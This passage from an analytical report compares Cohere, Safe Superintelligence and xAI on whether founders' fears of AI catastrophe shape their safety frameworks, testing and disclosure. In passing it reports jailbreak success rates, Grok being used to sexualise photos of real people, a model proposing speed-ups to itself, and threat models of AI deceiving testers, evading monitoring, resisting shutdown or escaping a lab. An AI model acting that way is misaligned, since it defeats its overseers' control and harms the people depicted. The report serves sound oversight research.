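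Cohere's red-teaming is more relevant to that question. Cohere says outside groups, such as the US standards agency NIST, may take part. In one exercise, testers reworded the model's safety instructions to see whether it would still follow them. Cohere turned the results into an evaluation and ran it on later models. This safety work would be useful whether or not anyone at the company feared extinction.

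The published results are more limited. Cohere's *Command R and Command R+ Model Card*, last updated in October 2024, covers toxicity and reports how two earlier models performed on nearly 24,000 prompts that test for bias about profession, gender, race, religion and politics. In its framework, Cohere promised to evaluate new versions on benchmarks like this one and publish the results. Cohere released its flagship, Command A+, on 20 May 2026. Neither of the two standard documents for developers, the Cohere Labs model card and the developer documentation from Cohere (2026), gives any safety results for the model or mentions a dangerous-capability evaluation. Cohere may have run tests and reported them elsewhere. The developer documentation does link to the summary of training data that EU law requires.

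Command A+ was the first model Cohere released under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and modification, according to VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations*. Its predecessor, Command A, had a non-commercial licence, according to LabIndex's *Command A Plus*. The change matters a great deal to law-abiding companies but hardly affects criminals, who would ignore a ban on commercial use.

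Cohere's usage policy applies to customers who use the model under a commercial agreement. Where the company can see how people use its models, it monitors for malicious requests and closes abusive accounts. As with Mistral's open models, these measures don't cover people who download the weights. Command A+ runs on as few as one or two specialised chips, and the most compressed version alone was downloaded about 86,000 times in a month.

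The marginal-risk argument that Mistral could make is probably stronger for Cohere, because Command A+ has 218 billion parameters, roughly a fifth as many as Large 4. But size is only a rough guide to dangerous ability, and Cohere could not use the regression rule to tell when the argument had stopped being true.

### What customers pay for

Cohere says that its priorities come from its customers. A bank that uses a model to analyse contracts loses money if the model invents a clause, leaks a client's data or stops working. A hospital has similar worries about patients' records. These buyers already have risk managers and regulators, and they ask suppliers for evidence. Cohere can therefore profit from investing in privacy, reliability and security even if nobody at the company believes in catastrophic risk from AI.

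Cohere uses its safety framework in its sales effort. Carahsoft, which sells technology to American government agencies, offers it as a Cohere white paper. When Cohere (2025) announced a partnership aimed at defence and intelligence customers, it cited the framework as an account of how it builds secure systems. Seventeen days after publishing the framework, the company posted an article in its *Secure AI* series titled "Secure AI that's good for business and won't slow you down".

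Cohere has continued to invest in security. In May 2026 it announced that it had obtained FedRAMP High authorisation, a demanding security approval that opens its models to US federal agencies. In October it agreed in principle to buy Aisle, whose AI systems find and repair software vulnerabilities (Deschamps, *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle*, 2026). It had completed the purchase by mid-November (Nichols, *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues*, 2026). Aisle's co-founder Jaya Baloo became Cohere's first chief information security officer. Cohere said when it announced the appointment that security, governance and compliance were becoming central requirements for customers.

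Cohere's pending merger with the German company Aleph Alpha should strengthen this pressure. Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) presents both companies as suppliers to governments and regulated industries. Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) report that Schwarz Group, the retailer behind Lidl, plans to invest $600 million and that Cohere's shareholders are due to receive about 90% of the combined company. Potter's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (2026) reports that the two companies signed the agreement in September, subject to regulatory approval. Because Cohere's existing owners would keep so large a share, the merger seems unlikely to give control to people with different views on extinction.

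Customers' demands sometimes conflict with protecting everyone else. Most of Cohere's customers run its models in their own environments, where Cohere cannot see what they type. That privacy is a large part of what they pay for, but it prevents Cohere from noticing misuse. Customers also dislike models that refuse harmless requests, so Cohere tries to minimise refusals and lets customers choose how strict the model should be.

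Open weights fit the same sales pitch. Cohere (2026) advertises Command A+ to organisations that want to run AI on their own machines, even cut off from outside networks. Nick Frosst, another co-founder, also gives a political reason. In July 2026, when Cohere signed an open letter supporting open weights, he wrote that without users' control the technology would be "just another piece of tech oligarchy control", according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (2026). Conviction and commercial interest both favour open weights, so the release policy cannot show which matters more.

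Customers will not pay to prevent harm that falls on other people. A bank, for example, gains almost nothing from proof that its supplier's model cannot help a stranger make a biological weapon. Governments are a possible exception, because protecting the public is their job. A defence ministry could demand such proof before buying, but the security requirements Cohere advertises mostly concern the ministry's own data and systems.

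### Belief and the choice of risks

Cohere and Mistral both have sceptical chief executives, so belief alone does not explain why only Cohere has a framework. Demand from business customers does not fully explain the difference either, since Mistral also sells to banks and manufacturers. That demand made a framework useful to Cohere, but someone at the company still had to decide to write it.

Gomez's beliefs are a better explanation of the framework's contents. The framework emphasizes observable harms and treats catastrophic ones as doubtful, which closely matches what he had been telling journalists since 2023. His 2026 essay is subtitled "AI Needs Evidenced Standards", and "evidenced risks" is the first of the framework's three principles. A founder who feared an AI takeover would find it hard to approve a document that sets such dangers aside. But an indifferent founder with the same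 customers might have approved the same text, so the match doesn't prove that Gomez's beliefs shaped it.

Cohere's response to hacking could help show which of the two explanations is right. Gomez now accepts that AI makes cyberattacks cheaper, and Cohere owns a company that specialises in finding vulnerabilities. If his beliefs determine which risks the framework covers, its next version should limit how much a model can help an attacker, even when the victim isn't a customer. If customers determine the coverage, Cohere will probably sell them better defences and leave the regression rule as it is.

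## Safe Superintelligence: a founder who stresses the danger and a lab with little to inspect

Cohere's chief executive calls an AI takeover a science-fiction story, but his company has published a safety framework. The situation at Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is nearly the reverse. Its chief executive, Ilya Sutskever, has warned that AI could cause human extinction, but SSI has released no model and says very little about its work. Better evidence exists from his time at OpenAI, where he tried to act on the same concern inside a company with products to sell.

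### Sutskever's record at OpenAI

In 2023 Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025, *The Problem*). That July he and Jan Leike announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. In *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023), they wrote that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" and that OpenAI had no way to stop such a system from going rogue.

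Existing training methods rely on people to judge a model's answers, and people cannot reliably judge work that is beyond their own abilities. The team therefore planned to build an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and run it on a huge scale. Other AI systems would help people evaluate its work during training. Automated searches would look for bad behaviour and warning signs inside the model. Finally, the researchers would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their methods caught them.

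This work needed a lot of computing power, and OpenAI promised it 20% of what the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that six people familiar with the team's work said that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

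The promise was also vague, which made it hard to enforce. According to one of the six, OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI still had about three years to deliver when it broke up the team. The announcement also said that many teams would contribute to the work, so OpenAI could have counted computing power those teams used.

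By then Sutskever had lost his influence. As a member of OpenAI's board, he voted in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and he gave Altman the news. The staff rebelled, Sutskever wrote that he "deeply regretted" his part, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, though he did not formally leave the company until May 2024.

The memos that Sutskever and others compiled about Altman were largely about honesty. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of them as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) instead describes the dispute behind Altman's dismissal roughly as a worried scientist trying to slow down a reckless company. Concerns about honesty and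 safety are connected. Fortune (2025) reports that Sutskever said he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI", and someone who believes AGI could end humanity has an unusually strong reason to care whether the person in charge is truthful. But a director with no opinion about extinction might also vote to remove a chief executive they thought was lying.

The team's fate is more useful evidence. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough political influence to get it computing power, and five of them said the shortage worsened after the failed dismissal. If so, Sutskever's concern improved OpenAI's practice a little while he had influence. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. In that case, even a co-founder, chief scientist and board member could not get his own safety team the resources the company had publicly promised.

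### The plan for Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company opened offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv and promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", according to Fortune (2024). It planned to build one product, a safe superintelligence, and to sell nothing before that. This structure looks like a response to Sutskever's experience at OpenAI.

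Sutskever told Bloomberg at the time that he meant safe "like nuclear safety", as opposed to the "trust and safety" work that technology companies do to moderate content. This makes his priorities almost the opposite of Cohere's, whose framework focuses on everyday harms and sets catastrophic ones aside. GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* criticises his definition as too narrow and asks whether a system that perpetuates racial bias would still count as safe.

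In its mission statement, SSI says it will "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". It doesn't explain how to measure whether safety is ahead, or what SSI would do if safety fell behind. OpenAI's 20% promise was vague, but it included a figure, so the team could complain if it received less.

By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure of the plan. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether SSI still intended to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". He said the plan was attractive because companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs on them, while a lab outside it can wait until it is ready. But he thought superintelligence might take a long time, and he saw great value in letting the world see powerful AI, because people cannot imagine it from essays. He now placed more importance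 on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", and said this might affect SSI's plans. Even if SSI did go straight to superintelligence, he expected it to release the system gradually.

He also said the system might be like an eager, superintelligent 15-year-old, knowing little at first and learning to be a programmer or a doctor after deployment. He expected AI that could learn as well as a person, and then surpass people, in 5 to 20 years.

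Sutskever told Patel that "the whole problem is the power" and that a strong enough system pursuing even a sensible goal single-mindedly might produce results people would hate. He wanted the first superintelligences to care about all sentient life and some cap on the power of the strongest ones, though he wasn't sure how to impose it. He announced no tests, thresholds or commitments for SSI. When Patel asked what set SSI apart, Sutskever pointed to its technical approach, which centres on generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations.

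Sutskever suspects that alignment is difficult partly because models generalise unreliably, which makes their learning of human values fragile. If he is right, research that makes SSI's models more capable could also make them safer. But if better generalisation improves a model's abilities and not its grasp of human values, SSI is hastening the danger. SSI could be sincere in either case, and outsiders cannot tell which is true without seeing results.

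Sutskever also predicted that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" once their systems began to feel powerful, and said that even most people who work on AI cannot imagine what is coming. If he is right, warnings about future AI do little to change a lab's conduct until its staff see something frightening. A lab's distance from the leading models would then predict its safety practices better than its founder's interviews would.

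### What outsiders can see

Most of the public information about SSI is about its funding. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) counts about $8 billion from three rounds: $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, and $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. The $5 billion figure comes from a Bloomberg report cited by Verdict, and Nvidia did not disclose its share. Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reports that Alphabet, whose Google models would compete with any SSI product, invested in 2025. SSI has about 50 employees.

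The company has changed leaders once. Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025, and Sutskever refused. Gross, then chief executive, left that June and joined Meta. In SSI's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever announced that he was now chief executive, Levy was president and the technical staff still reported to him. He did not say who, if anyone, could overrule him on safety. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive and used it, though the dismissal lasted only a few days.

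The Nvidia deal gives SSI access to a new generation of chips and, according to NVIDIA (2026), will increase its computing power by an order of magnitude. Nvidia got "rare access" to SSI's research before investing. This is the only outside examination of SSI's work that either company has announced, and it is weak evidence of safety because an investor wants to know whether the research is worth funding, and Nvidia also gains if SSI needs more of its chips. Neither company has said that Nvidia checked for dangerous capabilities.

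FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) found no model, product, paper or public demonstration from SSI in its first 29 months, up to 14 November 2026. SSI's mission statement, its updates to the end of 2025 and its announcement with Nvidia do not mention a safety framework, a dangerous-capability evaluation, an outside safety tester or a signed safety pledge. SSI could not have been an original signatory of the Seoul commitments, because Sutskever founded it the month after the summit.

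### The model that investors expected in August

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, it looked as though SSI would soon release something outsiders could examine. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides is an investor in SSI, said on a podcast that the lab planned to launch its first model in August. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another investor, then wrote that he had just gained access to the most important model release of the year, but did not name the model or its maker. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, connected the two remarks and added an unverified rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, which lets a model keep learning after its initial training.

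The launch did not happen. FutureSearch found that SSI had still released nothing by mid-November, and SSI appears to have released nothing since. Globes reported a claim that people close to Sutskever were already testing the model privately, but neither SSI nor any named tester has confirmed it. SSI has published no safety documents for such a model.

Investors have a reason to talk up a company they partly own, so their hints are weak evidence of its progress. FutureSearch put the chance of any public release or demonstration before the end of 2026 at 5%. It considered continued silence through 2028 the most likely outcome, at 42%.

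### Whether withholding a model is a safeguard

Someone who admires SSI could argue that its silence doesn't matter, because withholding a model protects the public better than any document. A person who wants a model's help making a biological weapon has to query or download it, and SSI offers the public neither option. This is a stronger barrier than a filter, which a determined user may get around, but it works only as long as nobody steals the weights and the company does not quietly give access to people who might misuse the model.

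Another part of the argument is that companies with customers compete on release dates, and every week of testing delays a release. Products also take chips away from safety research. When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". SSI has no products, so it can test for as long as it likes without missing a release date, and its researchers don't compete with customers for chips.

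The argument so far shows that SSI has an unusually good opportunity to be careful. To conclude that it is careful, one must also assume that it uses the time and computing power it saves for safety work, and that it can recognise when a system is safe enough to release. Neither assumption is easy to check, and SSI's promise to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" counts against the first. A lab without customers can also feel pressed for time if it wants to build superintelligence before its rivals do.

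Withholding a model also does little about dangers that arise inside the lab. Bensinger and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, expect human extinction if researchers build it with anything like today's understanding. They argue that the danger comes from the system's own goals, so it doesn't depend on customers. A sufficiently capable system might deceive its testers or break out of the lab's computers before anyone decided to sell it. Sutskever could reply that SSI exists to improve on today's understanding. But internal testing has already caused trouble on a smaller scale. Anthropic's models, for example, broke into real organisations' systems during tests. SSI's new chips will probably increase this kind of risk, whatever it decides about release.

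Waiting until the system is ready has a further problem. If SSI builds the fast learner that Sutskever described, the system will acquire many of its skills after deployment. SSI could test the initial system in private, but not the skills it would later learn on the job, such as those of an experienced doctor or programmer. Patel made a related objection in the interview, arguing that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Sutskever's answer was gradual release, which is sensible but implies that keeping a system private can only delay some of the danger.

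Secrecy also prevents anyone else from finding SSI's mistakes. Sutskever and Leike wrote in a footnote to the Superalignment announcement that solving alignment includes providing evidence that convinces "the machine learning and safety community". By that standard, SSI cannot show that it has solved alignment while only its staff and selected investors have seen the work. The secrecy also has a commercial explanation, since an unpublished idea may be most of what SSI's investors are paying for. Sutskever told Patel that he had opinions about how to make models learn more like people but that "circumstances make it hard to discuss in detail".

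Finally, investors may lose patience. SSI describes itself as insulated from "short-term commercial pressures", but it has taken billions of dollars from funds that expect a return. When Patel asked how the company would make money, Sutskever replied that the answer would "reveal itself". Globes reports, without citing a source, that some investors are already pressing him to show progress. Sutskever's refusal to sell to Meta is some evidence that he can resist such pressure, but he may have refused because he believed SSI would eventually be worth much more than Meta was offering.

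If SSI releases something soon, its reasons will be hard to identify. Sutskever has said that showing AI to the public early is good for safety, and his investors would like to see a product, so either his beliefs or their demands could explain the release. The accompanying documents would be more informative. For example, a detailed report of biological-weapons tests would be better evidence that Sutskever cared about the danger, because investors have little reason to insist on one.

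### Why silence is missing data

No one outside SSI knows enough to give it an F for publishing no framework or an A for releasing no dangerous model. As with any lab that publishes nothing, outsiders couldn't tell careful testing from no testing.

If a lab advertises its model's coding scores but leaves out its safety results, readers can reasonably suspect that the results are poor or that the lab never ran the tests. SSI publishes neither kind of result, so its silence on safety gives less reason for that suspicion. It has also had fewer occasions to publish, because labs usually issue a system card when they release a model, and many legal duties begin only with a release or a certain level of revenue. Mistral has released many models and promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, so we can infer more from the lack of one at Mistral than we could at SSI.

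SSI discloses very little, and how much that matters depends on what it has to disclose. A lab with small experimental models may have little to report, but one with a system close to superintelligence would be withholding information of great public importance. Nobody outside SSI can tell where it falls between these two cases, and comparing its funding with its output doesn't help.

SSI should therefore count as missing data in the comparison between founders. If it counted as a success, any alarmed founder who disclosed nothing would support the theory that belief drives practice, and the theory would be almost impossible to refute. Counting it as a failure would penalise Sutskever for staying out of the market, which he chose partly for safety reasons. But leaving SSI out also makes the comparison less reliable, because few labs have founders who stress extinction.

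### What SSI could publish without revealing its methods

SSI could disclose much about its safety practices without explaining how its models learn. It could publish a safety framework specifying which abilities would make it stop training, who would make that decision and who could overrule Sutskever. It could also describe how it limits staff access to its strongest models, commit to reporting serious incidents and disclose what share of its computing power goes to safety. To avoid the confusion over OpenAI's promise, it would need to define what counts as safety work and report the share every quarter. Defining safety work might be awkward for a lab that treats safety and capability as one problem.

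Outside testers could examine SSI's internal models under a confidentiality agreement and publish only their conclusions. Nvidia's access shows that SSI can let outsiders see its research when it wants to. The testers could report, for example, whether a model gave novices meaningful help with biological weapons or tried to evade monitoring, without describing its design. FutureSearch suggests that SSI could also signal progress through a technical report on alignment, without giving anyone access to a model. It says Sutskever has left open the possibility of publishing safety work.

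Publishing test results would put SSI at some commercial disadvantage. Sutskever told Patel that when a lab releases something new, rivals learn that "something different is possible", even if they can't see how it works. A report that SSI's model had passed some threshold of ability might have the same effect and speed up the race he wants to avoid. SSI would reveal much less by publishing stopping rules and lines of authority, and it could do so before it had a model to test.

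## xAI: a founder who warns of extinction and a lab with failing grades

xAI is a better test than Safe Superintelligence of whether a founder who fears AI catastrophe runs a careful lab. It releases a new Grok model every few months and publishes safety documents for most of them, while Safe Superintelligence discloses too little to judge. Almost a decade before he founded xAI, Elon Musk was warning that AI could destroy humanity.

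### Musk's warnings

In October 2014 Musk told the writer Walter Isaacson that he was worried about "recursive self-improvement", in which a machine repeatedly redesigns itself to become more capable. He said such a machine would have "a very bad effect" if its goals were harmful (Geier, 2014, *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*). That month he also told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat". *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revisits his best-known line from that period. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports that he later said people must merge with machines to overcome the threat, and that it was "insane" to worry more about name-calling than about whether AI would destroy humanity.

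Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023. Later that month he signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In August 2024 he said California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and follow them. The governor vetoed it. That October, while xAI was raising billions of dollars, Musk told a conference in Riyadh that AI would most likely be great but had a 10–20% chance of going bad (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

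Musk's statements in 2026 vary a good deal in tone. He told jurors that AI "could kill us all". In July he predicted that humans would no longer be in control in ten years, but also promised an "age of amazing abundance" (The Economist, *Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). Asked about the danger at a summit in Los Angeles, he joked that we are all going to die anyway (TRT Haber, *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*). In October he again told Isaacson that AI might be an existential threat (Lenta.ru, *Маск назвал искусственный интеллект экзистенциальной угрозой для человечества*, 2026). On 1 December he told Tablet magazine only that the chance of runaway AI destroying humanity was not zero (新浪网, *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零*, 2026).

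Fortune (2026) describes Musk as having "consistently painted a utopian picture" of AI's future. But he has also put the chance of disaster at 10–20%, which is compatible with that optimism because it leaves an 80–90% chance of something better. Musk still belongs among the alarmed founders, because few people would board an aeroplane with a 10–20% chance of crashing. His latest remark, that the chance is not zero, is much weaker evidence of alarm, since even Arthur Mensch, who calls extreme risks science fiction, could agree with it.

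### A draft framework and a missed deadline

xAI signed the Seoul commitments and therefore owed a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. It published a draft dated 10 February, the day the summit opened. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) applied only to future models "not currently in development", so xAI could follow it without changing anything about the models it was already building. The company planned to update the draft within three months, but did not do so until 20 August, more than three months late.

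In July, between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, writes that the company claimed to have tested the model internally but had not published the results. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, xAI also had not described in any detail how it built the model. That same month, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, the social network Musk owns. xAI published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) with the new framework in August, about six weeks after the model's release.

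The August framework from xAI (2025) covered malicious use and loss of control, and included numerical thresholds. For loss of control, xAI would deploy a model if it lied in fewer than half of its answers on MASK, a test of whether models report what they believe under pressure to lie. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. An honest model might still resist being shut down. The limit was also very lax, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed.

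On 31 December xAI (2025) replaced this document with one stating that it complies with California's new law on frontier AI, which took effect the next day. The timing suggests that xAI was responding to the legal deadline, since Musk's stated views on risk did not change that week.

### Sexualised images on X

By November 2025, xAI had documented some sensible safeguards. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes filters that reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. But xAI's refusal test used single written requests, even though Grok could also generate and edit images.

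Within weeks, users of X were getting Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, which it posted publicly. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which made little sense as a safeguard because anyone willing to pay could still use it. As regulators in several countries began investigating, xAI said it would also stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. On 22 January, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable", citing poor age verification and failing content moderation.

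xAI released a feature with a foreseeable and illegal use, and fixed it only after public outrage. Some people who fear extinction object to using episodes like this as evidence about catastrophic risk, because they think a model's danger depends mainly on its capabilities and a lab that prevents offensive output has done almost nothing to prevent a takeover. They are right that sexualised images are little evidence of whether Grok could escape human control, but the episode is evidence of xAI's habits. A lab with the same habits would be badly placed to handle a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because it might not get a chance to fix its mistake.

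### The merger and the Index

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. The AI business now trades as SpaceXAI, though its legal name is still XAI LLC, according to xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that by July SpaceX had gone public and bought the coding startup Cursor, and was pitching Grok mainly for coding and office work. Musk remains SpaceX's chief executive and chairs its board.

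In the AI Safety Index published that month, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and its overall grade fell from D to F, so its lower rank wasn't only due to other labs improving. The decline may partly reflect a change in the test. The Future of Life Institute had added two indicators, on major incidents and military use, to the Current Harms domain, which xAI failed. xAI's best grades were Ds for its safety framework and for sharing information. It got a D- for risk assessment and failed everything else.

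The Institute criticised xAI for publishing no data on whether its models can do AI research. This is a serious gap because a model that is good at AI research could speed up the creation of its successors, which is close to the process Musk described to Isaacson in 2014. The Institute also found no procedure connecting the framework's thresholds to deployment decisions, so xAI could release a model that exceeds a threshold. It saw no evidence of "a meaningful safety team" either. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI says it actively hires safety researchers but doesn't say how many, and it did not answer the Institute's survey.

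Musk would find it hard to dismiss these grades as the work of people who don't share his fears. He gave the Institute $10 million for safety research in 2015 and signed the pause letter it organised in 2023.

### What xAI has published since the Index

A new framework from xAI (2026) took effect on 30 June, after the Institute had finished collecting evidence. It partly addresses one of the criticisms, because xAI now says it will evaluate models before wide release and go ahead only if it finds the risks "acceptable". But xAI does not say how much risk is acceptable, and it has dropped the numerical limit on lying. Although the old limit was too weak to be much use, outsiders could check whether a model had met it.

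Under the new framework, xAI also commits to a full risk assessment only once a year and "may" run smaller evaluations when it updates a model. xAI released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 between July and September, so its models could change a lot between full assessments.

In its framework, xAI calls exact loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", giving the example of a superintelligent system that escapes its developers and wreaks havoc. Cohere took a similar position in its own framework, but xAI goes further by promising to train models against deception and to test AI agents in controlled environments. Even so, someone who read only the two frameworks would probably not guess that one founder considers extinction a serious possibility and the other considers it a distraction.

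xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, does contain data on AI research, but presents it as a selling point. In one experiment, xAI asked an early version of the model to make itself run faster. Over five hours the model worked through 297 possible changes and proposed seven, three of which xAI now uses. Together they raised the speed at which Grok reads prompts by 3.1% and the speed at which it writes answers by 1.5%. These are small gains, and a faster model is not a smarter one. But xAI describes such work as progress toward models that help train their successors, and neither the card nor the framework sets a limit on this ability. Musk's company is now advertising an early form of what he warned about in 2014.

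The card's tests for misuse are better than xAI's reputation suggests. The company measured hacking and biological knowledge with safeguards switched off, and gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version to test for hacking. Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous request in xAI's internal tests on biological and chemical weapons. Results on jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals, were mixed. Jailbreaks from xAI's standard set succeeded 0.04% of the time, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5, but the success rate on a public set called StrongREJECT rose from 1.5% to 3.9%.

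xAI also reports that the model falls below its framework's safety thresholds for biological knowledge. Readers cannot check this, because the framework in force gives no figures. The card has much less on loss of control. It reports how often the model lies under pressure and how often it abandons a correct answer to agree with a user, but no tests of whether it would evade monitoring or resist shutdown.

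The biology software company LatchBio tested Grok 4.6's biological safeguards. xAI says Grok was the only system to score above 50% both at refusing hazardous tasks and at completing routine ones. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* found that nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model's own reasoning, while other companies' models relied mostly on separate filters. This helps biologists, because a model that takes the purpose of a request into account is less likely to block harmless work, but it leaves less protection if someone gets the model to comply with a hazardous request.

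Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September. xAI says the model set new records on LatchBio's test and on HackerBench (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). The HackerBench record means less because xAI created that test. The company promises a detailed model card for each of its frontier models but does not appear to have published one for Grok 4.7, even though this release has a new base model and longer training on harder tasks. If it has not published one, xAI has repeated its omission with Grok 4, despite three new frameworks and a merger in between.

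### Whether Musk believes his warnings

xAI's record counts against the idea that alarmed founders run careful labs. Someone who wants to keep that idea could reply that Musk isn't really alarmed. Some of his warnings have certainly suited him. A pause in 2023 would have held back OpenAI while he was setting up a competitor, and when he testified in 2026 he was suing OpenAI's chief executive. But in 2014 he had no AI company to protect, and SB 1047 would probably have applied to xAI too.

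Musk seems more likely to be deceiving himself than lying. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, thezvi suggests that Musk approaches existential risk in ways that let him justify his actions and sleep at night. On this view, Musk is afraid but avoids any conclusion that would require him to slow down.

Whichever is true, this defence makes the idea much less useful. Engineers and legislators can't observe Musk's beliefs directly. If his statements don't reveal those beliefs, they can't use the statements to predict how xAI will behave.

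### How fear can justify racing

Musk may also be sincere and think the danger is a reason to hurry. On this view, someone will soon build AI far more capable than people, whether or not Musk takes part. How that AI treats people will depend on who trains it, and Musk believes he would train it better than his rivals. Only a leading lab can influence the outcome, so xAI has to become one, even if that means testing less.

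Musk thinks his AI would be safer because it would be honest. *AI existential risk*, a page on the fan site Muskwiki, quotes him as saying that "whatever AI wins" (a phrase that assumes a race) should be a "maximum truth seeking AI" that nobody forces to lie.

If Musk thinks the main danger is an AI that learns to lie, that belief may explain why xAI uses MASK, much as Aidan Gomez's views seem to have shaped Cohere's framework. It is harder to explain why the threshold requires a model to tell the truth only half the time, since a founder who believed that dishonest AI could destroy humanity would surely want a stricter one.

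A larger problem with the racing argument is that it works only if xAI's models are safer than its rivals' models, which takes research. A founder persuaded by the argument might neglect paperwork, but he should protect his alignment researchers above almost everything else. The Institute found no meaningful safety team at xAI, and this counts against the explanation more than a late framework does. Racing doesn't explain the image scandal either, since blocking sexualised pictures of children would not have slowed xAI's research.

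Rivals can use the same argument, and each new competitor gives the others another reason to rush. For example, Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because he did not trust Google to develop AI safely, then started xAI after losing faith in OpenAI.

If fear can lead a founder either to slow down or to speed up, predicting what his lab will do requires knowing both whether he is afraid and whether he thinks anyone can stop his rivals. A theory that includes both beliefs might be true, but it is much harder to test with interviews, because founders discuss the danger more often than their assumptions about competitors.

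### Whether anyone can stop a release

A founder's concern may also fail to influence the people who decide what to release. At OpenAI, Sutskever, who did not run the company, could not get his safety team the computing power it had been promised. Musk, by contrast, runs xAI and could at any time give a safety officer the power to block releases, so he is responsible if xAI's safety staff lack authority.

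Musk may not realise there is a problem. He runs several large companies and cannot follow every test. thezvi also thinks he has the communication problems of authoritarian leaders, whose subordinates often hesitate to bring them bad news. Weak authority among safety staff would fit the image scandal, in which xAI acted only after the harm was public. But xAI would have looked the same from outside whether its safety staff had objected and been overruled, had never objected, or hardly existed.

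### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Private records would be the best test of Musk's sincerity. If his emails and messages, some of which may emerge in lawsuits, show that he treats extinction as a talking point, the racing argument becomes irrelevant. SpaceX's filings could help too, because a public company can face legal action for misleading investors about serious risks. A filing that played down dangers Musk describes in interviews would cast some doubt on his sincerity, although lawyers write such documents cautiously and he might have little to do with the wording.

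xAI's use of computing power would help to distinguish insincerity from racing. If Musk is racing to build a safer system, xAI should be spending heavily on alignment research even when it publishes little. If his fear is only for show, it has no reason to. The company could settle much of this by disclosing what share of its chips goes to safety work.

Musk's response to a slowdown would be even more revealing. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they would support a pause if all the leading companies stopped together under verifiable terms. Such a deal would remove Musk's reason to race, so he should welcome it if he means what he says. In his interview with The Economist, he proposed that rival labs review each other's frontier models. He could start by inviting them to test the next Grok before its release and publish their findings, without waiting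 for a wider agreement.

To find out whether a lack of authority is the problem, outsiders would need to know what happened when someone at xAI objected to a release. Former employees could say whether Musk heard the objection and who overruled it. Lack of authority would be the most likely explanation for xAI's earlier failures if Musk gave a safety officer a veto and testing then improved while his public warnings stayed the same.

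## Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba: similar labs whose leaders say different things

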